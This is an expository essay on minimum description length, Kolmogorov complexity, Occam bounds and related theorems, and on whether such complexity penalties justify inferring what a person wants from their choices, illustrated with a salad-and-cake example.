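# Complexity penalties and preference inference: what minimum description length and Occam-style priors do and do not justify

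## What complexity penalties are and what preference inference asks

A complexity penalty is any term in a learning procedure that favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions, other things equal. Statisticians and computer scientists use such penalties to choose between explanations that fit the same data, and often present them as an exact form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. The two main versions are minimum description length (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, and a prior probability based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

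Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from its behaviour or other evidence. Economists do this when they estimate what workers value in a job, and engineers do it when they want a machine to pursue the aim behind a human demonstration. People make mistakes, so a record of what someone did usually fits many accounts of what they wanted. Researchers disagree about whether favouring accounts with shorter descriptions is a neutral way to choose among them, and their disagreement depends on exactly how some terms are defined.

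### Codes and description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits (0s and 1s) needed to state it in a fixed language or code. A code gives each object its own string of bits, called a codeword. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses an alphabet of three letters, where a becomes 0, b becomes 10 and c becomes 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so anyone reading from left to right knows where each one stops, and 0110 can only mean "aca". Codes with this property are called prefix codes, or prefix-free codes. If c became 01 instead, its codeword would begin with the codeword for a, and 010 could mean "ab" or "ca". The sender would then need an extra symbol, such as a comma, to separate the letters.

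Kraft's inequality limits how many short codewords a prefix code can have. The sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all objects x, where L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, must be at most 1. The three-letter code exactly meets this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the inequality by giving each codeword the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that codeword. The codeword 0 gets the left half, 10 gets the next quarter and 11 gets the last quarter. A codeword of length L always gets an interval of length 2^(−L). Two intervals could overlap only if one codeword began with the other, which a prefix code rules out, so the interval lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can cut the line into intervals of the right sizes and read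 off a prefix code.

Numbers that are never negative and add up to at most 1 behave like probabilities. (If they add up to less than 1, the remainder can be assigned to an imaginary outcome that never happens.) *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out how to convert between code lengths and probabilities. Code lengths L(x) give weights 2^(−L(x)), and any probability distribution P gives code lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an object with a 3-bit codeword has weight 1/8 and one with a 13-bit codeword has weight 1/8,192. A penalty on length is therefore equivalent to a prior that falls with length, which is usually called an Occam-style prior.

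Choosing a code does not commit anyone to believing that the matching distribution generated the data, and Grünwald stresses that there may be no such generating distribution. The code has to be chosen before the data are seen, because someone who has already seen a sequence can always invent a code that encodes it as the single bit 1. A code chosen beforehand can shorten no more than about one in 2^k strings of a given length by more than k bits, because there are too few short codewords. The chance that it shortens a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million.

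### Two-part MDL and a thousand coin tosses

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the observation that the number of digits it takes to write down a series of measurements depends on the model one assumes. His proposal was to pick the model that makes the description shortest. In the two-part version, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits that state the data D to someone who already knows the hypothesis. For the second term the natural choice is −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis makes probable are cheap to write down.

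Two codes can record the results of 1,000 coin tosses. The plain code writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so it always uses 1,000 bits, which amounts to treating the coin as fair. The second code first states a bias and then uses it to encode the tosses. The best-fitting bias is the observed share of heads, and because the number of heads can be anything from 0 to 1,000, stating it takes log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 10. If 200 tosses came up heads, the stated bias is 0.2. Each head then takes 2.32 bits and each tail 0.32, so the tosses take 722 bits and the whole message takes 732. A flag to show which code is in use would add one bit to either, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

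| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Bits to state the bias | Bits for the tosses, given the bias | Total with a stated bias | Total with the plain code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.0 | 721.9 | 731.9 | 1,000 |
| 510 | 10.0 | 999.7 | 1,009.7 | 1,000 |
| 559 | 10.0 | 989.9 | 999.9 | 1,000 |

If 1,000 tosses give 510 heads, a bias of 0.51 fits them better than a fair coin does, as the best-fitting bias nearly always will. But the better fit shortens the description of the tosses by only about a third of a bit, and stating the bias takes ten bits, so two-part MDL keeps the fair coin. At 559 heads, the better fit saves more than ten bits, and MDL chooses the biased coin.

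Ten bits is more than we need to state the bias. A sample of 1,000 tosses is too small to distinguish a bias of 0.200 from one of 0.201, so giving them separate codewords wastes bits. Rissanen worked out the best precision, and Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the resulting code length: a model with k adjustable numbers, fitted to n data points, takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus a remainder that does not grow with n. For one bias and 1,000 tosses, that comes to about 5 bits. If a coin lands heads 550 times, stating its bias shortens the encoding of the tosses by a little over 7 bits, which is enough to offset the 5 bits but not the 10. So for the same tosses, MDL selects the fair-coin model under the finer code and the biased-coin model under the coarser one.

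Minimising the two-part sum is the same as maximising 2^(−L(H)) × P(D|H), a prior times a likelihood, so at this level two-part MDL is ordinary Bayesian inference with an Occam-style prior. Later MDL theory moved from stating a single hypothesis first towards universal codes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes these as merging a whole family of distributions into one code that is nearly as short as the best member would have allowed in hindsight. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, count the two-part code as the oldest member of this class and add that it still matters in practice. It is also the version of MDL that applies most directly to questions about what someone wants.

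### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The coin codes capture only one kind of pattern, an uneven share of heads. A general-purpose programming language can express any pattern that a computer can produce. We fix one such language and call it the reference language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in the reference language that outputs x and stops.

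Grünwald's example is a string of 10,000 bits made of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line loop of about 43 characters, or roughly 350 bits, can print it. A biased-coin code uses only the fact that a quarter of the bits are 1s, so it needs more than 8,000 bits. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly just print the string in full, so it will be about as long as the string.

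If no program is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality applies to programs too, so the weights 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior over everything a program can describe. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than its rival's starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. *Meaningful Information* splits the shortest description of an object, whose length is K, into a part that picks out a suitable machine and a part that is the input for that machine, much as MDL separates hypothesis from data. Some writers on preference inference use "minimum description length" to mean K itself.

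How much depends on the reference language? The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Suppose A and B are two general-purpose languages. Someone can write, in A, an interpreter that runs programs written in B. Any B program then becomes an A program if one puts the interpreter in front of it, so the shortest description in A is longer than the shortest description in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds the other way round. Hence there is a constant c, fixed by the two languages and independent of x, such that

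|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant c hardly matters for a long enough string, such as one whose shortest program is a billion bits long when c is 10,000 bits. But the theorem sets no upper limit on c. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that c can be arbitrarily large, and that one can build a perverse language in which a favoured hypothesis is the single symbol 0 and every rival is enormously long. Even a modest constant matters if two hypotheses are close in length, because a difference of 100 bits multiplies the odds between them by 2^100, or about 10^30. Grünwald raises the same problem for small samples, where the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. Defining a reasonable reference language is an open problem.

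A second difficulty is that K is uncomputable, so no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. If one could, a fairly short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Compression software still gives upper bounds, because a compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is a description, but there is no general method for confirming that no shorter description exists.

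Practical MDL deals with both difficulties by giving up generality. Practitioners choose a restricted code, such as one for biased coins or for polynomials of various degrees, in which they can always compute the shortest description. Such a code misses some patterns. The biased-coin code, for example, does not capture the repetition in a string that repeats 0001. The theorems about how well such methods predict future data mostly concern these restricted codes or idealised learners that use K.

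### Policies, rewards and planners

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers supply a numerical reward and a system learns to act so as to collect as much of it as it can. Preference inference tries to work out the reward from the behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists some people who face this problem: a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. Each has a log of situations and choices, but no record of what the person was trying to achieve.

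The formal version of the task is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which recovers a reward function from observed actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each situation and action and represents what the agent wants. Engineers want R rather than just a copy of the behaviour because a machine that only imitates a driver will repeat the driver's errors and have no guidance on an unfamiliar road. A machine that pursues the driver's goals instead might drive better than the driver.

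Most IRL methods assume that people choose the best action for their reward function, perhaps with some random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human errors are often systematic. People are inconsistent over time, feel losses more than equal gains, forget things and plan only a few steps ahead, and these errors do not average out as random ones would. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for all such errors by splitting the agent into two parts. The later arguments for and against complexity penalties use their vocabulary.

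- A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, including situations that nobody has observed.
- A planner, written p, is a map from reward functions to policies. Give it any reward function and it returns the behaviour of an agent who has that reward function and this particular mixture of skill and bias. All the agent's rationality and irrationality sits here.
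- A decomposition of π is a planner and a reward function that together yield it, so that p(R) = π.

The planner must specify what a person would do under reward functions other than their own. It therefore contains more than a description of their behavior, because it also covers what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the easiest case for the observer, in which the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer can then predict every action, so it learns nothing from watching further and only has to find the right decomposition.

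A result proved by Kang shows that perfect prediction of choices can leave their explanation open. Econometricians explain varied choices by supposing that each option gets a private random boost on each occasion, and that the agent then takes the best. One school of IRL supposes instead that the agent draws some value from keeping its choices random. With the right scaling, the two models turn the same reward function into exactly the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices, however long, could be evidence for one over the other. This ambiguity is harmless here because both models can use the same reward function, but it is less harmless if the competing explanations imply different rewards.

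### Salad in the morning, cake in the evening

Suppose a person orders salad each morning for that evening's dinner, from a kitchen that allows changes until the meal is served. As dinner arrives, the person always switches to cake.

Suppose a person chooses salad every morning and cake every evening for a hundred days. A code that uses one bit per choice needs 200 bits to record all 200 choices. Only four fixed rules pair a morning choice with an evening choice, so stating the rule "salad in the morning, cake in the evening" takes 2 bits. Given the rule, the choices take no further bits. Two-part MDL therefore selects this rule, which can be used to forecast day 101.

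At least three accounts of what the person wants for dinner fit the evidence. We can state them in terms of the planner, where the higher-scoring option is the one to which the reward function gives the larger number.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants salad and gives in to temptation | 1 for salad and 0 for cake, morning and evening | Takes the higher-scoring option in the morning; takes cake in the evening whatever the scores | Keep the cake out of reach |
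| The person wants cake and orders salad out of misplaced duty | 1 for cake and 0 for salad, morning and evening | Orders salad in the morning whatever the scores; takes the higher-scoring option in the evening | Order cake in the morning |
| The person wants just what they choose at each hour | 1 for ordering salad in the morning, 1 for taking cake in the evening, 0 otherwise | Takes the higher-scoring option both times | Leave both choices alone |

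Each planner, applied to the reward function beside it, gives salad in the morning and cake in the evening, so all three pairs are decompositions of the same policy. They predict the same behavior but imply incompatible ways to help, and an assistant that acted on the wrong pair could work against the person's preferences every evening.

More evidence of the same kind may not settle which account is right. Suppose that on some mornings the person asks the kitchen to refuse any change later in the day. Most people would take this as a sign that the person really wants salad. But a defender of the second account can treat the request as another act of misplaced duty and adjust the planner to match. The first reading is surely more natural, but it remains open why, and whether its naturalness has anything to do with description length.

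MDL separates a pattern from the noise around it, but noise in this sense is different from a mistake. On Rissanen's view, as Grünwald reports it, noise is the number of bits still needed to write down the data once the model is known. Eating cake every evening is perfectly regular and so contains no noise, even if every slice is a mistake by the person's own standards. Choices can also be very noisy without any of them being mistakes, as when a person picks at random between two desserts they like equally.

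One can still apply a complexity penalty to the decompositions themselves, by treating the pair (p, R) as the hypothesis and the behaviour as the data. The two-part sum is then L(p, R) + L(D|p, R). Every decomposition of the observed policy makes the behaviour certain, so the second term is always zero. In the coin example, a short hypothesis could lose to a longer one that fit the tosses better. Here every candidate fits perfectly, so the ranking depends only on the length of the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that length is a poor criterion, because pairs built mechanically from the policy are among the shortest. Others think that the shortest pair may be the intended one.

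A complexity penalty may well help an observer predict what the person will order tomorrow, but that doesn't settle whether it helps the observer infer what goal the order serves.

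## The view that short descriptions earn their place by predicting well

The main defence of complexity penalties is that a short hypothesis that fits many past cases will probably fit most future cases too. There are few short hypotheses, so it's unlikely that any bad one among them would fit a large sample by chance. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple.

Anselm Blumer and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987). They proved that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also a method for "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had defined three years earlier. A PAC learning method finds, with high probability, a hypothesis that makes few errors on new cases.

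### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner receives m examples, each a case paired with the right answer. The cases come independently from a fixed source, and the answers follow a fixed rule. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new case from the same source. A hypothesis fits the sample if it gets all m answers right. L(h) is the length of hypothesis h in bits, and δ is the risk of being misled that the learner will accept.

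1. Take a single hypothesis whose error is above ε. It gets one random case right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m cases right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. Give each hypothesis its own threshold, ε(h) = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. Longer hypotheses get higher thresholds.
3. Put this threshold into the expression above. The chance that h has an error above ε(h) and still fits the sample is at most e^(−ε(h)m), which equals δ × 2^(−L(h)).
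4. The chance that this happens to at least one hypothesis is at most the sum of the separate chances. By Kraft's inequality the weights 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most δ.

Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of L bits that fits the sample has an error of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

The result holds for all hypotheses at once, so it also holds for whichever one the learner picks after looking at the data. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains the unequal thresholds as a way of dividing a total allowed risk of δ among the hypotheses. Most of it goes to the hypotheses that the learner weighted most heavily beforehand.

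For a hypothesis of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, so the error is at most 0.72%. A hypothesis that errs on 1% of cases fits all 10,000 examples with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^(−44). There are only about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, so the chance that any 100-bit hypothesis with that error rate fits every example by coincidence is around 3 in 10^14.

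| Length of the hypothesis (bits) | Examples | Error at most, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.72% |
| 120 | 10,000 | 0.86% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 69% |

A hypothesis of 10,000 bits can store 10,000 yes-or-no answers, so fitting that many examples is no evidence that it will predict new ones. The bound on its error rate is 69%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. For a 120-bit hypothesis, considering a much wider range of alternatives raises the bound only slightly. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out that replacing an expert's list of hypotheses with a general list a million times as long adds only about 20 bits. With 10,000 examples, that raises the bound by 0.14 percentage points.

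If a learner always picks the shortest hypothesis that fits the examples, its choice can't be longer than the true rule, because the true rule fits too. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the length of the true rule, even if that length is unknown.

Finding the shortest hypothesis is often computationally hard, but some compression is enough. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*, require only that the length of the hypothesis grow more slowly than the sample, roughly as m^β for m examples and some β below 1. The number of examples needed rises steeply as β approaches 1. In the dominant term of their bound, halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 4 if β is 0.5 and by 1,024 if β is 0.9.

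The converse also holds for many classes of rule. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved in 1990 that if a learnable class is "closed under exception lists", then some method can learn it by compressing the sample. Closure under exception lists means, roughly, that changing a rule's answers on a short list of cases gives another rule in the class. The length of the hypotheses their method produced depended on the required confidence. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, so learning to predict and learning to compress are equivalent for these classes.

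*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that the theorem comes "closer than one might have thought possible" to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, but only if simple means short, and not, for example, having few kinds of entity. Kearns and Vazirani are more guarded and call it a formal justification "in a restricted setting". The restriction is that future cases must come from the same source as past ones.

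### Solomonoff's predictor

People's choices are not independent draws from a fixed source. What someone orders tonight may depend on what they had for lunch, or on a resolution they made last week. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a predictor that does not assume independence. It takes every program that computes probabilities for the next observation from the earlier ones, gives each an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and forecasts with the weighted average rather than picking one hypothesis. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the programs that gave that observation a high probability.

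Suppose that the true process μ is itself one of these programs, with a shortest form of K bits. The mixture M gives a record x the probability M(x), which is a sum with one term for each program. One of the terms is 2^(−K) × μ(x), and none of the others can be negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x).

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about bits:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

The two logarithms are the code lengths of the record under the mixture and under the true process, so the mixture's code is at most K bits longer, however long the record is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the argument to any system that receives inputs and returns outputs. They conclude that if a program can describe the system's behavior, the mixture will quickly learn to predict it, and the bias in the starting weights will soon fade.

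Solomonoff's convergence result restates this in terms of forecasts. Let the observations be bits, let p_t be the true probability that bit number t is a 1 given everything before it, and let q_t be the mixture's forecast. The expected loss over the whole record is a sum of expected losses at each step. Measured in natural units rather than bits, the total is at most K ln 2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the expected loss at each step is at least 2(p_t − q_t)². Adding up the steps and dividing by 2 gives

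Σ E[(p_t − q_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K,

where ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. If the true process takes 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most 347 in expectation. The forecasts can then be wrong by 0.1 or more about 34,700 times on average, and no more than that even if the record goes on for ever.

The person who orders salad and then eats cake is a small example. Suppose the mixture contains only the four possible fixed rules, each 2 bits long and so weighted 1/4. Two of the rules predict salad on the first morning and two predict cake, so the mixture gives salad a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit when the person orders it. The two remaining rules make different predictions for the evening, so the mixture loses another bit when the person eats the cake. After that it predicts every choice with certainty. The total loss is 2 bits, and the squared errors add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, which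 is below the limit of 0.69.

Like K, the full predictor is uncomputable and depends on the reference language, so Solomonoff's result is an ideal for judging practical methods. But the result assumes very little about the data. The true process may be partly random and may depend on its entire past, provided that some program computes its probabilities.

### Noise and hypotheses that nobody can list

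The Occam bound, as derived above, requires a hypothesis that gets every past answer right. Real data contain errors and chance events, and a hypothesis that fits all of them is usually too long to be any use. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the standard extension. Only the first step of the derivation changes. In place of the chance that a bad hypothesis fits perfectly, one uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the share of errors in a sample falls well below the true error rate. The learner spends the risk δ on the different hypotheses as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

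error on new cases ≤ error on the sample + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

For a 100-bit hypothesis, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 6.0 percentage points, compared with 0.72% for a perfect fit. Noise makes the guarantee much weaker, but the length of the hypothesis enters in the same way.

The bias of a coin can be any number between 0 and 1, so nobody can list the possible biases and give each its own codeword. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, deal with this by bounding the average error over a region of good hypotheses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence replaces the length L and measures how far the learner has to move from its prior to reach that region. Suppose a coin landed heads 200 times in 1,000, the prior treats all biases alike, and any bias from 0.18 to 0.22 would do about equally well. That range covers 1/25 of the prior, so naming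 it takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. Picking out one of 1,001 exact values takes about 10. As Wilson explains, someone who doesn't care which member of the region they end up with gets the remaining bits back.

MDL theorists have also proved consistency results. If the data are independent and the true distribution has a finite code length, two-part MDL eventually predicts as well as the true distribution does. This guarantee can fail if every hypothesis on the list is false. In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and John Langford show that common MDL and Bayesian classification methods can then continue to perform worse than the best available hypothesis, however much data they get. They also prove that a learner which minimises the Occam bound, with the penalty under the square root, does approach the best hypothesis. The exact form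 of the penalty therefore matters, which may be important for models of human choice, since these are surely all false in some respect.

### Do trained neural networks favour simple functions?

Neural networks look like a counterexample to this view. They often have more adjustable numbers, called parameters, than training examples, and nobody builds in a preference for short descriptions. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image classifiers can perfectly fit images with random labels, so they can memorise. When trained on real labels, the same networks do well on new images.

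Wilson argues that the old bounds explain this if one measures the network's length after compression. Uncompressed, a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits. For 50,000 training images, the added term in the noisy bound would be nearly 15, which is useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1. But trained networks compress well, and the bound holds for the compressed length. His recipe is to train the network in any way, measure its training error and the size of the compressed file, and put both into the formula. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this kind of method on a network with millions of parameters. They showed, with at least 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 90%.

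Wilson replies to the random-label experiment that a network which memorises such labels will not compress, so the bound becomes uninformative, as it should. He cites Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, who in 2017 obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits and uninformative ones when the labels were noisy. He also reproduces the networks' behaviour with a much simpler model, a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits simple curves to simple data but is still flexible enough to fit pure noise.

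A bound of this kind applies to an already trained and compressed network. It doesn't explain why training would produce a compressible network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied that question in a setting small enough to measure. Their networks had to learn functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions (about 3 × 10^38). One can write each function as a 128-bit string and estimate its complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which works much like file compression.

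They first set the parameters of untrained ten-layer networks at random 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its estimated complexity. The network thus has something close to an Occam-style prior before it has seen any data.

Then they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

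Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity was responsible by weakening it, which in networks of this type can be done by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The altered networks still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but they did significantly worse on simple targets. This is because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each function has to halve with each bit to keep the total probability at each level of complexity the same. If the probability of a function of K bits fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of 100 bits would together be about 500 times as probable as those of 10 bits.

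Another of their experiments tests the Occam bound almost directly. They had a learner sample at random from the functions that fit 100 training inputs and were no more complex than a fixed limit. Its error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target function. Above that point, the error grew linearly with the limit, as the bound suggests. Raising the limit made little difference to the network with the strong bias toward simplicity, since it rarely produced complex functions anyway.

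Networks with a weaker preference for simplicity also made more errors on two standard image collections, when trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The gap narrowed when the experimenters gave a quarter or half of the digit images wrong labels, which makes the target more complex.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps networks generalise, because the experimenters varied the preference itself and saw the error change. It is weaker evidence about current large language models, because the networks were small and of a basic type, and Mingard and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in large models to other biases that come from the training process. Their result also depends on the targets being simple, since no preference helps when averaged over all possible targets.

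### When the new cases come from somewhere else

Yang and three colleagues, including McAllester, who started PAC-Bayes, test the limits of the argument in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026). They accept the Occam bound in full, but ask what happens when test cases come from a different source than the training cases.

They compare two ways for a language model to work through a problem that contains smaller problems. In chain of thought, the usual way, the model writes all its working in one long text and can read all of it at every step. In the recursive way, it opens a separate text for each smaller problem and passes back only the answer. Both kinds of model train on the same runs. The recursive model needs fewer examples to become accurate on new problems from the same source, but the chain-of-thought model catches up. When problems require even modestly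 longer working than in training, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy collapses, while the recursive model stays accurate on far longer problems.

Yang and colleagues trace the failure to the preference for short rules. In the training problems, the value of some intermediate step may happen to equal the final answer. Copying that value is then a shorter rule than working out the answer, and it fits every training example, so a learner that minimises description length will choose it. The Occam bound still holds, because the copied value is nearly always right on problems from the same source. On other problems the copying rule and the true rule give different answers, and no number of examples from the original source would reveal the difference.

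*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* had already proposed a practical response to cases like this, which is to train a deliberately limited network first and treat its success as a warning sign. Its reasoning is that evolution took millions of years to solve the problems that interest machine learning, and engineers have struggled with them for decades, so a trivial solution that seems to work probably relies on a superficial feature of the data. Without refuting the predictive case for short descriptions, both papers show that it concerns prediction under familiar conditions, and that a strong preference for brevity can do harm when conditions change.

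### Predicting what a person will do

When these theorems are applied to preference inference, the natural hypothesis is the person's policy. Each example pairs a situation with what the person did, and the error is the share of new situations in which the policy predicts the wrong action. If a person follows a rule of 1,000 bits, an observer who picks the shortest policy that fits needs about 70,000 recorded choices to guarantee an error below 1%. At 20 recorded choices a day, collecting them would take nearly ten years, and a rule of a million bits would take about 9,500 years.

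Advocates can reasonably reply that these bounds are upper limits and that learners often do better. More importantly, the length that counts is the length given what the observer knew beforehand. Wilson measures the complexity of a trained network given its architecture, so the architecture adds nothing to the length. Similarly, an observer who has learned from other people's records how humans tend to eat, work and procrastinate could use a code that gives ordinary habits short descriptions. Only this person's peculiarities would then need many bits. The theorems allow this, provided the observer fixes the code before seeing the person's own record.

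Human choices are also partly random, and they depend on one another. The square-root bound allows for randomness, and Solomonoff's result allows for both. Suppose the observer is an assistant that starts keeping the cake out of reach. Later evenings then come from a different source than the earlier ones on record, so the Occam bound no longer applies. Solomonoff's bound still applies if the true process includes how the person reacts to the assistant, because it limits the total error over the whole history. But it doesn't limit when the errors occur, and many could fall in the first weeks after the assistant steps in.

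Under those conditions, advocates may claim that enough data and a short enough true process will yield accurate predictions of what a person does. This includes not only choosing meals but also asking the kitchen to refuse any later change, complaining the next morning about having eaten the cake, and answering "salad" when a friend asks what one really wants. An observer who predicts well in this sense can predict all of these actions, but even a complete record of them does not by itself determine the person's reward function.

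## The view that the guarantee comes from the chosen code, not from simplicity

By the Occam bound, a 100-bit hypothesis that fits 10,000 examples has an error of at most 0.72%. If a programmer had revised the code before anyone saw the data, so that the same hypothesis took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 7.0%, although the hypothesis's answers and true error would be unchanged. The revised code might also give 100 bits to a rule full of arbitrary exceptions, and the 0.72% bound would then apply to that rule if it fit the examples.

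Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that the guarantee has little to do with simplicity. The derivation requires only that the weights be fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. Reassigning codewords among the hypotheses doesn't change the sum, so the theorem also holds for a code that gives its shortest codewords to the hypotheses most people would call convoluted.

The guarantee depends on how many hypotheses the learner considers, not on how simple they are. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues published their theorem. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes his remark that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". Suppose someone lists 2^100 hypotheses in advance, none with a description shorter than a million bits. If one of them fits 10,000 examples,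 its error is at most 0.72%, the same bound as for a 100-bit hypothesis. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proved a result of this kind for what he called an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of hypotheses with long descriptions.

The bound is only useful if some hypothesis on the list fits. A list of 2^100 hypotheses drawn at random would almost certainly contain none that fits even 200 yes-or-no examples. Short programs in an ordinary programming language do much better, presumably because many patterns in the world have short programs in such languages. But that depends on the world and the language, and the theorem doesn't prove it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos complained in 1999 that results of this type give no guidance on how to choose the list.

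Sterkenburg accepts that limiting complexity is one way to keep a list of hypotheses short, because complex hypotheses outnumber simple ones on most measures. This may explain why a preference for simple hypotheses often works, but it doesn't justify that preference over other ways of keeping the list short.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert published the results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to show that no way of learning is better than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, a learner guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. The table counts the wrong guesses of three learners, all of which guess T on the first day.

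| History | Always guesses T | Guesses the same as yesterday | Guesses the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible learners makes no errors on one history, one error on three histories, two errors on three and three errors on one. This is because we can work out the history from the learner and which of its guesses were right, so the eight histories match the eight possible patterns of right and wrong guesses one to one. If every history is equally likely, each learner is wrong half the time on average. Wolpert proved a similar result for learners that classify new cases after seeing labelled examples.

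Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Cross-validation, a standard procedure, tests several methods on held-out data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. On Wolpert's interpretation, keeping the method with the most errors would be equally justified. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general point as a formula in which a learner's performance depends on an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible truth. An inner product measures how well two lists line up, so a learner does well to the extent that its assumptions match the world.

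The usual reply is that the average weights all possible worlds equally. If all histories are equally likely, then after a thousand tasty bowls the next is still as likely to be bad as good. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that nobody can learn anything in such a random universe, so we should expect all learners to do equally badly there. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) similarly concludes that learning is possible only if we exclude such artificial cases.

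Wolpert answered that anyone who says the real world is more orderly than this average has to justify the claim, and that other ways of weighting the worlds could favour any learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because his conclusion depends on weighting all worlds equally. They also doubt that it means anything to say that the universe draws learning problems from a probability distribution.

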